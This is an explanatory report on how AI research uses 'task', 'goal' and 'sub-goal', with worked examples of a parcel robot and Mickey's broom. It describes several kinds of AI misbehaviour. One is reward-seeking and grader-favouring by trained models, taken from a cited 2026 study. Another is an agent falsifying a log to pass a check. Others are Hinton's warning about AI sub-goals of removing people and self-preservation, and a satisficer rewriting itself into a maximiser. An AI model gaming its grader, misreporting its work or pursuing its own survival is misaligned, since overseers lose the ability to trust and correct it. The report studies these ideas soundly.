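# Tasks, goals and sub-goals in AI systems: what the words mean and whether optimisation creates sub-goals

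## Background: what is optimised, and what does the optimising

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) describe their systems with words mostly used for people and animals. A *task* is what someone outside the system has set it to do, using examples, a reward, a written instruction or a procedure. A *goal* is an outcome that the system's behaviour aims at. A *sub-goal* is an intermediate outcome that matters only because it helps to reach a further goal, such as finding a key in order to open a door. "Goal" is the most ambiguous of these words, since it can refer to something people wrote down, a pattern in what a system does, or something represented inside it.

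People also used these words in a public disagreement in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the *Atlantic* in September that even with no malicious person involved, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). Hinton gave the example of a system assigned to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent system would conclude that getting rid of people was the best way to do it, while a really smart one would work out that whoever gave the assignment wanted a better world for people to live in. He also worried that a system would protect its own survival to finish its job. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that certain sub-goals serve most final goals, so systems will widely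 pursue them.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane took the opposing view in November, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals while working on a task, but denies that the goals are the agents' own, because people set the aims that those sub-goals serve.

Hinton and Cochrane disagree less than they appear to. Both think that people supply the starting goal and that the system comes up with steps nobody asked for. Hinton's fear does not depend on who owns the goal, because a system that removed people to lower carbon dioxide would have removed them either way. Cochrane's denial gives no assurance about what an agent will do. Neither statement explains what a sub-goal in such a system consists of or how it got there. Explaining that requires knowing how engineers make these systems.

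### Models, training and reward

In this report, a *model* is a neural network, a very large formula that turns an input into an output and contains many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers specify an *objective function*, which is a formula that scores how well the network does, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights to improve the score (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*).

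For a network that labels photographs, the objective function might be a *loss*, a number that grows as the labels get worse. In gradient descent, the learning algorithm runs the network on some photographs and computes the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss, one round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight and η is a small number that scales the step. *Training* consists of repeating that round many times.

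*Reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to systems that act. At each moment the system is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Teaching slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe the policy as the core of the arrangement because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. They also note that choosing an action may require extensive computation, such as a search.

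The quantity optimised is the total reward over time, which engineers usually write as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (if γ is exactly 1, all rewards count equally). The *value function* gives the expected total future reward from each state under a given policy. A state that gives no reward itself can therefore have a high value if reward usually comes later.

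The rest of this report uses one small example. A robot has to deliver a parcel to a destination behind a locked door. The key is 2 steps from the start, the door is 3 steps from the key, and the destination is 1 step beyond the door. Picking up the key and unlocking the door take no extra steps, so the shortest successful route is 6 steps long. The robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door.

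Most of the systems in the current dispute are *language models*, networks that produce text, and they go through both kinds of training. Bengio describes the sequence in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay of September 2026. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate what people have written. Those people were pursuing goals, so the patterns the network reproduces carry some of those goals. Reinforcement learning follows, and Bengio divides it by what it rewards. One kind rewards correct answers to problems that somebody can check, which teaches the model to produce a chain of reasoning before it answers. Another, agentic training, rewards the completion of tasks that involve software tools or other people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that an AI system trained to predict their ratings would score highly.

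A *language-model agent* is such a model running in a loop. It asks for an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to execute, the surrounding software carries the action out, and the result goes back into the model, which continues from there. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from the public and sorted them into 13 groups with the help of a language model. In the end Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on one short sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

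In that sentence, "goal" means little more than that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal need not come from a person, because in some products one language model sets it for another. In the same piece, Willison denies that AI agents can form their own goals as people do. An engineer can therefore use "goal" to define an agent and still agree with Cochrane.

### Training, the trained policy and search

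To *optimise* is to select, from many possibilities, one that scores high on a measure. Training does this by comparing settings of a network's weights and repeatedly moving towards better ones, and it produces a single network at the end. For the parcel robot, the learning algorithm would have it try many times and raise the probability of the actions that came before a delivery.

Training produces a policy. People often call the policy an optimiser too, but in this case because it reliably brings about some outcome. In use, the policy carries out a single sequence of actions, each of which changes what it can do next, so it cannot try many sequences and keep the best.

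A system can also optimise while it acts. A chess program scores many possible continuations and plays the move that comes out best. A robot with a map could compare routes in the same way before it moves. This kind of optimisation searches over plans and does not change the weights. A system may or may not do it.

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimisation process. A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and discard it without consequence, because only the final choice matters. Training a network and searching through chess moves are both selection. A *control* process steers along a single path. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and corrects its course until it hits. The success of a selection process can be measured fairly objectively by comparing its final choice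 with a random one from the same set. To judge a controller, an observer has to decide what else might have happened, and may have to infer what the controller was steering towards, since it need not represent that target explicitly. The two often occur together. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, where each move is final, and it chooses each move by selection.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and good results alone do not show that it is one. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold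 water. A network that labels photographs is generally not an optimiser either, although training optimised it for low error. The paper therefore distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, if anything.

Something can therefore be optimised without being an optimiser itself. A bottle cap is a clear example. A harder case is a guided missile, which may well compute its course from fixed formulae without comparing alternatives. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, such a missile has no goal, even though it tracks a target and adjusts to the target's movements. Demski finds this exclusion awkward and thinks things start to look like agents at some stage before they search, but does not say which stage, and ends the essay by admitting some remaining confusion.

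The choice of definition matters for sub-goals. If a robot searches over plans, "get the key" can be an entry in the plan that an engineer could in principle find and delete. If the robot only has a trained policy that reacts to what is in front of it, it may walk to the key every time without containing any such entry. Saying that both robots "have the sub-goal of getting the key" is true as a description of their movements, but leaves open what is inside them.

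Bengio's account does not distinguish between the two. It describes the trained system as searching approximately for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and adds that a larger model, trained for longer, searches better. This description may be useful for predicting behaviour, but behaviour alone cannot establish that the network computes such a search, because a policy that never compares two plans can produce the same actions.

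### What training leaves open

If a trained system does pursue something, it may not be what the objective function scored. Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training run, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may walk to a door or to a red object, and either behaviour is consistent with perfect performance in training.

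Their other illustration is evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. It produced humans, who plan and pursue aims but mostly do not care how common their genes become, and some choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy does not hold up under close examination, but it does show that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another.

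The word "reward" makes a particular version of the mistake easy to make in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the subject as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition does not specify what does the maximising. The learning algorithm does, in that it looks for policies that collect a lot of reward, but the resulting policy may or may not. The slides from Vanderbilt University teach the stronger reading, that the agent's sole objective is to maximise the total reward it receives over the long run.

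Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against that reading. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose an agent is trained to put rubbish in a bin. It gets reward when the rubbish goes in, and the learning algorithm then strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. The agent need not have computed anything about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something a system would want. One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as a tidy floor.

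The argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but, as Turner says, it does not rule reward-seeking out. The essay also left open what changes when the network is a pretrained language model. Pretraining text includes material about rewards and graders, so the model may already be able to reason about them before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen that reasoning.

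There is now some evidence that this happens. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers trained models further on artificial documents to make them believe that the grader, the part of the training set-up that decides the reward, favoured one behaviour while users or developers wanted another. They then counted how often the models chose each behaviour. They tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from intermediate points of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, the copies often chose the behaviour they believed the grader favoured, and this tendency rose during the run. In a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's favoured behaviour rose from 33% to 86% after training that deliberately taught the model to exploit flaws in its reward.

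A model that sides with a grader does not go as far as Turner's reward optimiser, which would take the reward and leave the task undone. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that a trained model will pursue only the useful things that happened to accompany its reward. We need experiments to find out what a system ends up pursuing, because we cannot infer it from the objective function or the word "reward".

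### Three questions about the key

An engineer who watches the parcel robot go to the key might say that it has the sub-goal of getting the key. "Sub-goal" here could refer to a line in the robot's instructions, a regularity in its movements, or something in its network that represents the key as a target.

Another question is when sub-goals arise. The robot's reward function doesn't include the key, but the robot can't deliver anything without it. Optimising for delivery may be enough to produce something inside the robot that is directed at the key, or this may require a particular kind of task or training, or a search over plans.

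Writers differ on whether the technical words can be used without their ordinary meaning. Bengio thinks they can, and asks readers to take "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight. Cochrane, in Information Age, regards even "agent" as misleading, because it implies an ability to act towards one's own goals. Hinton used the word "want" in the sentence about sub-goals.

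## How machine learning and planning use "task" and "goal"

Researchers could describe the parcel robot's job in at least five technical vocabularies. "Task" and "goal" mean something different in each, and some of the descriptions would not mention the key. The goals here are specifications that a person or another program writes down as a reward, a target or a condition.

### Tasks in machine learning

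The best-known textbook definition of machine learning, from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), contains the word "task" but not "goal". Under this definition, a program learns if experience E makes it better at some class of tasks T, as measured by P. In one of Mitchell's examples, T is playing draughts, P is the percentage of games the program wins, and E is practice games against itself.

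For the parcel robot, T could be delivering parcels behind locked doors, P the share of parcels that arrive, and E a few thousand practice runs. An engineer could replace P with the average number of steps per delivery, which would change what counts as improvement but not the kind of work the robot does. The key is a feature of the building and is not part of T or P.

P can also differ from the objective function that training uses. Developers usually judge a network that labels photographs by its percentage of correct labels, but they train it on a smoother loss. A tiny change in one weight rarely turns a wrong label into a right one, so the percentage has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

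A task in Mitchell's sense may be something hardly anyone wants done. In pretraining, a language model's task is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Developers set this task because a network that does it well is also useful for many other tasks, such as translation.

### Reward as the goal

"Task" has a more exact meaning in reinforcement learning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of online notes that follows Sutton and Barto's wording, a complete specification of the environment defines a task. The usual specification is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a starting state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The parcel robot's state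 therefore has to include whether it is holding the key. Otherwise the same action in the same state could have different results, depending on whether the robot had picked up the key earlier.

The discount factor γ helps determine what the task is. If γ is 0.9, a delivery on the sixth step is worth γ⁵, or about 0.59, at the start, while a delivery on the sixtieth step is worth about 0.002. An engineer who sets γ below 1 therefore makes speed part of the task, even if the reward function has no term for speed.

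Researchers use "goal" in two conflicting senses, according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022). It can mean maximising total reward, or it can mean a concrete accomplishment such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. In the first sense, every reinforcement-learning system has the same goal, and the reward function defines what counts as reward. In the second sense, a robot's goal might be to deliver a parcel.

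The *reward hypothesis* connects the two senses. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the system receives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed it in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton and Barto are more guarded in their teaching slides, where they ask whether one number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

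The same slides advise that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. An engineer following that advice would reward the delivery but not picking up the key. If the robot also got a reward each time it picked up the key, it might get more reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. When people train systems by giving feedback, they often reward both the final goal and the steps towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites several studies in which this happened. A reward function learned from such feedback can end up rewarding the steps as well as the goal.

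### What a reward function can express

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one fixed way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward that is +1 whenever the system takes the action that the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses richer definitions. In it, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and reward is only her means of conveying that task. The task itself can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies from better to worse, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function expresses a task if the total reward it assigns, counted from the start, sorts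 the policies or trajectories as the task requires.

They proved that, for each of the three definitions, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction.

The parcel robot can run into the same problem. Suppose the corridor to the key and the corridor from the key to the door each have a left and a right lane of equal length. The building's manager accepts either lane, as long as the robot uses the same one in both corridors. There are four policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, and only LL and RR are acceptable. A Markov reward adds one amount for the choice in the first corridor and another for the choice in the second. LL and RR together therefore earn as much as LR and RL together, because both pairs contain the same four amounts. The two totals could not be equal if LL and RR each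 earned more than LR and RL, so no Markov reward can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general rule for tasks defined by a set of best policies. A Markov reward can make exactly that set optimal only if the set can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. Under this rule, no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

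To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each set, they used an algorithm to construct a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the jobs people want done, so we can't infer from these figures how often an engineer will encounter the problem.

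The lane problem can also be fixed. If the robot's state includes the lane it used in the first corridor, a reward function can penalise a change of lane. The limit therefore depends partly on what the state records. But a reward that depends on the whole history is much harder to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

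In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treated a goal as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions a system could go through, and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

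Four of these are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. *Completeness* requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires that if the agent prefers A to B, and each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option C, the agent still prefers the mixture containing A.

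Ordinary engineering goals can violate independence. Suppose the manager wants parcels delivered as fast as possible, provided the robot collides with someone on no more than 5% of trips. Plan A is slow and has a collision rate of 5%. Plan B is fast but has a rate of 8%, so the manager prefers A. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and, on heads, uses a very slow, perfectly safe plan C. If it uses A on tails, the overall collision rate is 2.5%; if it uses B, the rate is 4%. Both rates are within the limit, so the manager now prefers B because it is faster. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case to show why problems with limits on averages do not generally reduce to maximising one reward.

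Their fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. It requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. In symbols, if u is the value of a history, then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the step and h is the rest. Under the lane rule, the left lane is the better choice in the second corridor if the first corridor was on the left, and the worse choice if it was on the right. This violates the axiom, because multiplying by such a factor can weaken or erase a preference but cannot reverse it.

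Completeness may be the hardest axiom for people to meet. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point to philosophers who hold that some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared. Similarly, a manager may have no view on how many scuffed walls would outweigh one late parcel, but any reward function that covers both will set a number.

The theorem does not depend on whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues first consider the preferences of the agent doing the maximising, then extend the theorem to the preferences of a designer who sends the agent rewards. The theorem therefore can't help to settle Cochrane's claim that an AI agent's goals are not its own.

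Even where a suitable reward function exists, people may write a poor one. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) repeats a finding about published reward functions for self-driving cars. A policy that crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would be acceptable under the most cautious of these functions.

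Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as one of many languages for goals. In their view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. Raising the robot's delivery reward from 1 to 2 therefore changes nothing. Another language is temporal logic, in which an engineer can write "the parcel is eventually at the destination" as a formula. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and temporal-logic formulas can each express some rankings of policies that the other cannot.

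The reward hypothesis is therefore a good working assumption for many engineering problems, but it does not hold for every goal a person could have.

### Goals as inputs

The robot described so far learns one job, and its policy chooses an action from the state alone. In *goal-conditioned* learning, the policy has a second input, the goal. If s is the state, g the goal and a the action, then a = π(s) becomes a = π(s, g). During training, the engineer changes g from run to run and rewards the robot for reaching it. The same network can then deliver parcels on one run and fetch the key on the next.

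Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give an exact version. A goal is a set of target states together with a time condition, which can be now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, in which the agent has to satisfy one before the next counts, and into alternatives, in which any one will do. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. An optimal agent is one that maximises the probability of satisfying the goal, for every goal in a given set. (Their theorem concerns what a competent agent of this kind must have learned about its environment.)

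In this notation, the parcel robot's job could be written as the sequence "key in hand, door open, parcel delivered". The specification now includes the key, in the same format as the delivery. If the engineer supplies only "key in hand", the input doesn't show that anyone wants the key for a further purpose.

Richens and colleagues let a goal include actions as well as states, and they count following instructions as goal-directed behaviour, so their "goal" covers much of what other researchers call a task. An input labelled "goal" may not function as one. For example, after poor training, the robot might ignore g and walk to the same room every time.

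### Conditions and activities in planning

A planning program receives a description of the starting situation and of the available actions, and works out a sequence of actions in advance. In classical planning the goal is a condition that the plan must satisfy. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists four kinds, and the parcel robot could have all of them:

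- An *achievement goal* must hold at the end, such as "the parcel is at the destination".
- A *maintenance goal* must hold throughout, such as "the robot is not on the stairs".
- A *transient goal* must hold at some point in the plan, such as "the robot has the key".
- A *resource goal* asks for as little as possible of something, such as steps or battery charge.

Terms vary even within machine learning and planning. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls a goal "transient" if a system can set it aside once reached, such as completing a parking manoeuvre. An "invariant" goal, such as avoiding collisions, is never finished. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress, since a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies most of them.

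Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, doubt that achievement goals and maintenance goals are different kinds. Any physical state has to last for some time, if only long enough for a sensor to detect it, so they treat achieving a state as maintaining it briefly. This is correct for physical systems, but the distinction is still useful in practice, because a robot can stop working on a delivery once it is made but has to keep avoiding people.

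*Hierarchical task network* planning starts from tasks, which are activities to carry out. An engineer supplies *methods* that break a task into smaller tasks until only actions the robot can execute directly are left. For the task "deliver the parcel", the method might be to fetch the key, unlock the door and carry the parcel through. Thórisson and colleagues note that people almost always break the tasks down by hand.

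The two approaches behave differently when circumstances change. If someone has already taken the parcel to its destination, the goal is true and a classical planner returns an empty plan, but a hierarchical planner still has an activity to carry out. If someone has left the door open, a classical planner looking for the shortest plan skips the key whenever that saves steps, while a hierarchical planner with only the one method still sends the robot to fetch the key.

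Programmers of software agents make nearly the same distinction when they separate *declarative* goals from *procedural* ones. A declarative goal describes a state, so the agent can check whether the state holds and try another way if the first fails. A procedural goal is a set of steps to execute. Once the robot has executed them, it is finished, even if the lock jammed and the parcel is still in the corridor.

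Henderson-Sellers, Tran and Debenham (2005), in *An Etymological and Metamodel-Based Evaluation of the Terms "Goals and Tasks"*, examined how roughly a dozen methods for designing agent software used the two words. They started from the dictionary, where a goal is a destination and a task is "a piece of work to be done". On the robot's route, "has the key" is a milestone at step 2, and walking to the key is the work done from step 0 to step 2. Some of the methods distinguished the two. Others used "task" for both, and one, Cassiopeia, called the overall goal the "collective task".

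They also found two meanings of "subgoal". It can be an interim state on the way to the goal, such as having the key, or one part of the goal itself. If the manager wants the parcel delivered and undamaged, "undamaged" is one part of that goal. They suggest calling this second kind a "goal part".

Their main recommendation was to drop the word "task" and use "action" for the work, but researchers did not follow it. The confusion they documented has practical consequences. If a designer specifies an activity when the customer wanted an outcome, the robot will fetch a key even when the door is already open.

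### The prompt, the benchmark and the grader

When a language-model agent receives its job in ordinary words, "task" may refer to several things. The *prompt* is the text of the request. A *benchmark item* is a standard test problem with a prompt, a starting environment such as a folder of code, and a way of checking the result. The *grader* is the person or program that scores the result.

The instructions an agent gets can differ from what its grader checks. In a typical programming benchmark, the agent gets a bug report and the code, and the grader runs a set of tests that the agent may not see. An agent can pass the tests without doing what the report asked. It can also fix the bug properly and fail, because the tests require a function with a particular name. If the parcel robot ran on a language model, its prompt might be "take this parcel to room 12", and its grader might check the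 delivery log. A robot that could edit the log could then get full marks by adding a false entry, without delivering the parcel.

The prompt and the score can each differ from what the person wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates a designer's *true reward*, which captures the designer's preferences over outcomes, from the *proxy reward* that the agent optimises. The true reward is too complex to write out exactly, and the agent does not know it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) likewise treats a task description as the starting point from which designers still have to construct a reward function. Saying that a model "did its task" can therefore be ambiguous, as with the copies of OpenAI's o3 model that often sided with the grader against users or developers.

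A definition from Thórisson and colleagues fits this situation well. A *problem* consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. A *task* is a problem that someone has assigned to an agent, and the assignment includes how the agent finds out about the problem. The agent may get a full description beforehand, some hints, or only rewards along the way. By this definition, the same delivery is one task for a planner, another for a robot that learns from reward and a third for a language-model agent.

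Their larger complaint was that AI had no theory of tasks. Aeronautical engineers can calculate how a change in wind speed will affect an aircraft, but there was no comparable way to calculate how much harder a second locked door makes the robot's task, or how similar that task is to one in another building. The theory they wanted would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts and estimate the time and energy each one needs, but they only sketched it. Ten years later, Abel and Ho still list the question of which axioms goals should obey as open.

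### Comparing the uses

| Field | What "task" names | What "goal" names | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (Mitchell) | A kind of work | Undefined; the performance measure is the nearest thing | Developer |
| Reinforcement learning | An environment with its reward | Maximum total reward, or a concrete result | Designer of the reward |
| Goal-conditioned learning | Reaching the supplied target | A target state given as input | User or another program, on each run |
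| Classical planning | Often the whole planning problem | A condition to make or keep true | User or engineer |
| Hierarchical task networks | An activity to carry out | Optional | Engineer, who also writes the methods |
| Language-model agents | The prompt or the benchmark item | What the prompt asks for, or what the grader scores | User, benchmark author or another model |

No single distinction fits all of these uses. The dictionary's contrast between a result and the work of reaching it fits planning and agent software but not reinforcement learning, where the task includes the goal because the specification of the environment includes the reward. Under a looser distinction that covers more cases, a goal is a criterion of success, and a task is an assignment that usually includes such a criterion along with a starting point and some means. Hierarchical planning is the exception, because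 an activity there can be a task without having an end state to check.

For the same 6-step trip, "get the key" is a task for a hierarchical planner and a possible input to a goal-conditioned policy, but it is not part of the reward function.

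## Tasks as goals with limits

Researchers who work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, also use "task" to mean a goal with a limit on how much there is to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the definition in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. He defined a task as a goal or sub-goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a limited part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because one more paperclip, anywhere and at any time, would be an improvement.

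*Task-directed AI* would be an advanced system that pursues a series of such goals, each supplied by its user. One researcher who commented on the entry at first thought "task AI" meant a system that doesn't act on its own. But Yudkowsky's limits apply to the job, not to the system's independence, so a task-directed robot could work unsupervised for a week.

"Deliver this parcel by noon" may not be a task by this definition, even though it looks like one. That depends on how the robot chooses its actions, as an example from a Disney film shows.

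### The cauldron

In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, analysed the scene in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). Soares imagines that Mickey wrote the broom a program that scores outcomes, predicts the score each available action will lead to, and picks an action with a high predicted score.

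Decision theorists call such a score *utility*. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the utility is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, the expected utility is the probability that the cauldron ends up full.

Now suppose that one pour fills the cauldron with probability 0.99. The remaining 0.01 covers a slow leak or a faulty camera. A further precaution, such as fetching another bucket, would raise the probability to 0.9999 and so add 0.0099 of expected utility. What the broom does next depends on what the precaution costs:

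| Cost of the precaution | Expected utility if the broom stops | Expected utility if it continues | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | Continue |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.9989 | Continue |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.9799 | Stop |

Limiting the outcome of a task does not by itself limit the means used to achieve it. The broom's task concerns only one cauldron, and no result scores higher than 1. But when effort carries no penalty, the broom takes one precaution and then looks for another.

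Yudkowsky explains that the search need never end if the broom follows Cromwell's rule, a maxim in probability theory that advises against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The broom then always leaves some chance that its camera or memory is wrong, so there can be an endless series of policies, each more laborious than the last and very slightly more likely to succeed. In practice, the broom stops only when it runs out of things it can do.

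Soares also blames what Mickey left out of the scoring function, such as a preference for a dry floor. The two faults make each other worse. If the broom had stopped after one pour, the omission would have done little harm, and if the function had covered everything Mickey cared about, the extra effort would only have been wasteful.

### Satisficing

One remedy is to have the broom accept a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. In Yudkowsky's version, the broom accepts any policy π whose expected utility, E[U | π], is at least 0.95. A single pour has an expected utility of 0.99, so it is acceptable. Further buckets would raise the probability of success but would not make the policy any more acceptable under this rule.

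The threshold has to apply to expected utility. Capping the utility of outcomes does not help, because the cauldron's utility is already capped at 1 and the broom still maximises the probability of reaching 1.

The rule's weakness is that it doesn't specify which acceptable policy to choose, and flooding the workshop also gives a probability above 0.95. Yudkowsky concedes this but still counts the rule as a task because it gives the broom no reason to prefer ever greater effort.

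Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that the gap is dangerous in a system that can modify itself. An agent that maximises U produces at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical agent that satisfices. A satisficer looking for a way to reach its threshold could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the details. If that is easier than working out a plan, it may be the first acceptable option the satisficer finds.

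The inequality shows that a satisficer is permitted to modify itself, not that it "wants" to, as the title claims. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan gains nothing by changing, but a commenter on the essay described a case in which it would gain. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, then 10 if it refuses the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. If it became a maximiser first, it would hold out for the 10, and its expectation would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target.

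But as other commenters pointed out, the satisficer could also have reached 9 by choosing a whole plan before the toss, one that included refusing the first offer. So the example works only if the satisficer judges each move separately and cannot commit in advance. Armstrong replied that a satisficer choosing whole plans would act like a maximiser in such cases anyway.

A threshold on expected utility also allows gambles that will probably fail. If utility is the number of paperclips, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected utility of 10 and passes a threshold of 9, although it almost certainly produces nothing. This can't happen with the cauldron, because no outcome is worth more than 1. A satisficing rule therefore works best when there is also a limit on how much an outcome can be worth, and even then something else has to rule out the flood.

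### Charging for effort, and deadlines

With an effort penalty, the broom maximises P(full | a) − c × effort(a), where a is a course of action and c is the penalty per unit of effort. After the first pour, only 0.01 of utility is left to gain, so if each precaution carries a penalty of 0.001, at most 10 can be worthwhile. If each one removes 99% of the remaining risk, as in the table, only the first is worthwhile, because the second would add just 0.000099.

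The discount factor in reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Suppose the parcel robot can spend one extra step on a precaution that raises its chance of delivery from 0.99 to 0.9999. With γ at 0.9, the extra step multiplies the value of the delivery by 0.9, so the precaution isn't worth taking. With γ at 0.999 it is worth taking, and with γ at 1 the extra step doesn't reduce the delivery's value at all.

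The penalty for effort has to be in proportion to the score for completing the task. If Mickey scores a full cauldron at 100 instead of 1, the same precaution is worth 0.99, and a penalty of 0.02 no longer stops the broom from taking it. The penalty also covers only the effort that somebody thought to measure. If Mickey counts only the broom's own movements, the broom can send a short message asking fifty people to guard the cauldron and incur almost no penalty.

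A deadline leaves the same gap. Yudkowsky supposes that Mickey wants the cauldron full by 1pm and gives no credit for anything later. The broom then has no reason to secure the cauldron for the following century, but it still has reason to pour as hard as it can until 1pm. The deadline also doesn't prevent the broom's actions before 1pm from causing damage later. To prevent that, designers would need to add a penalty on side effects and specify which effects count.

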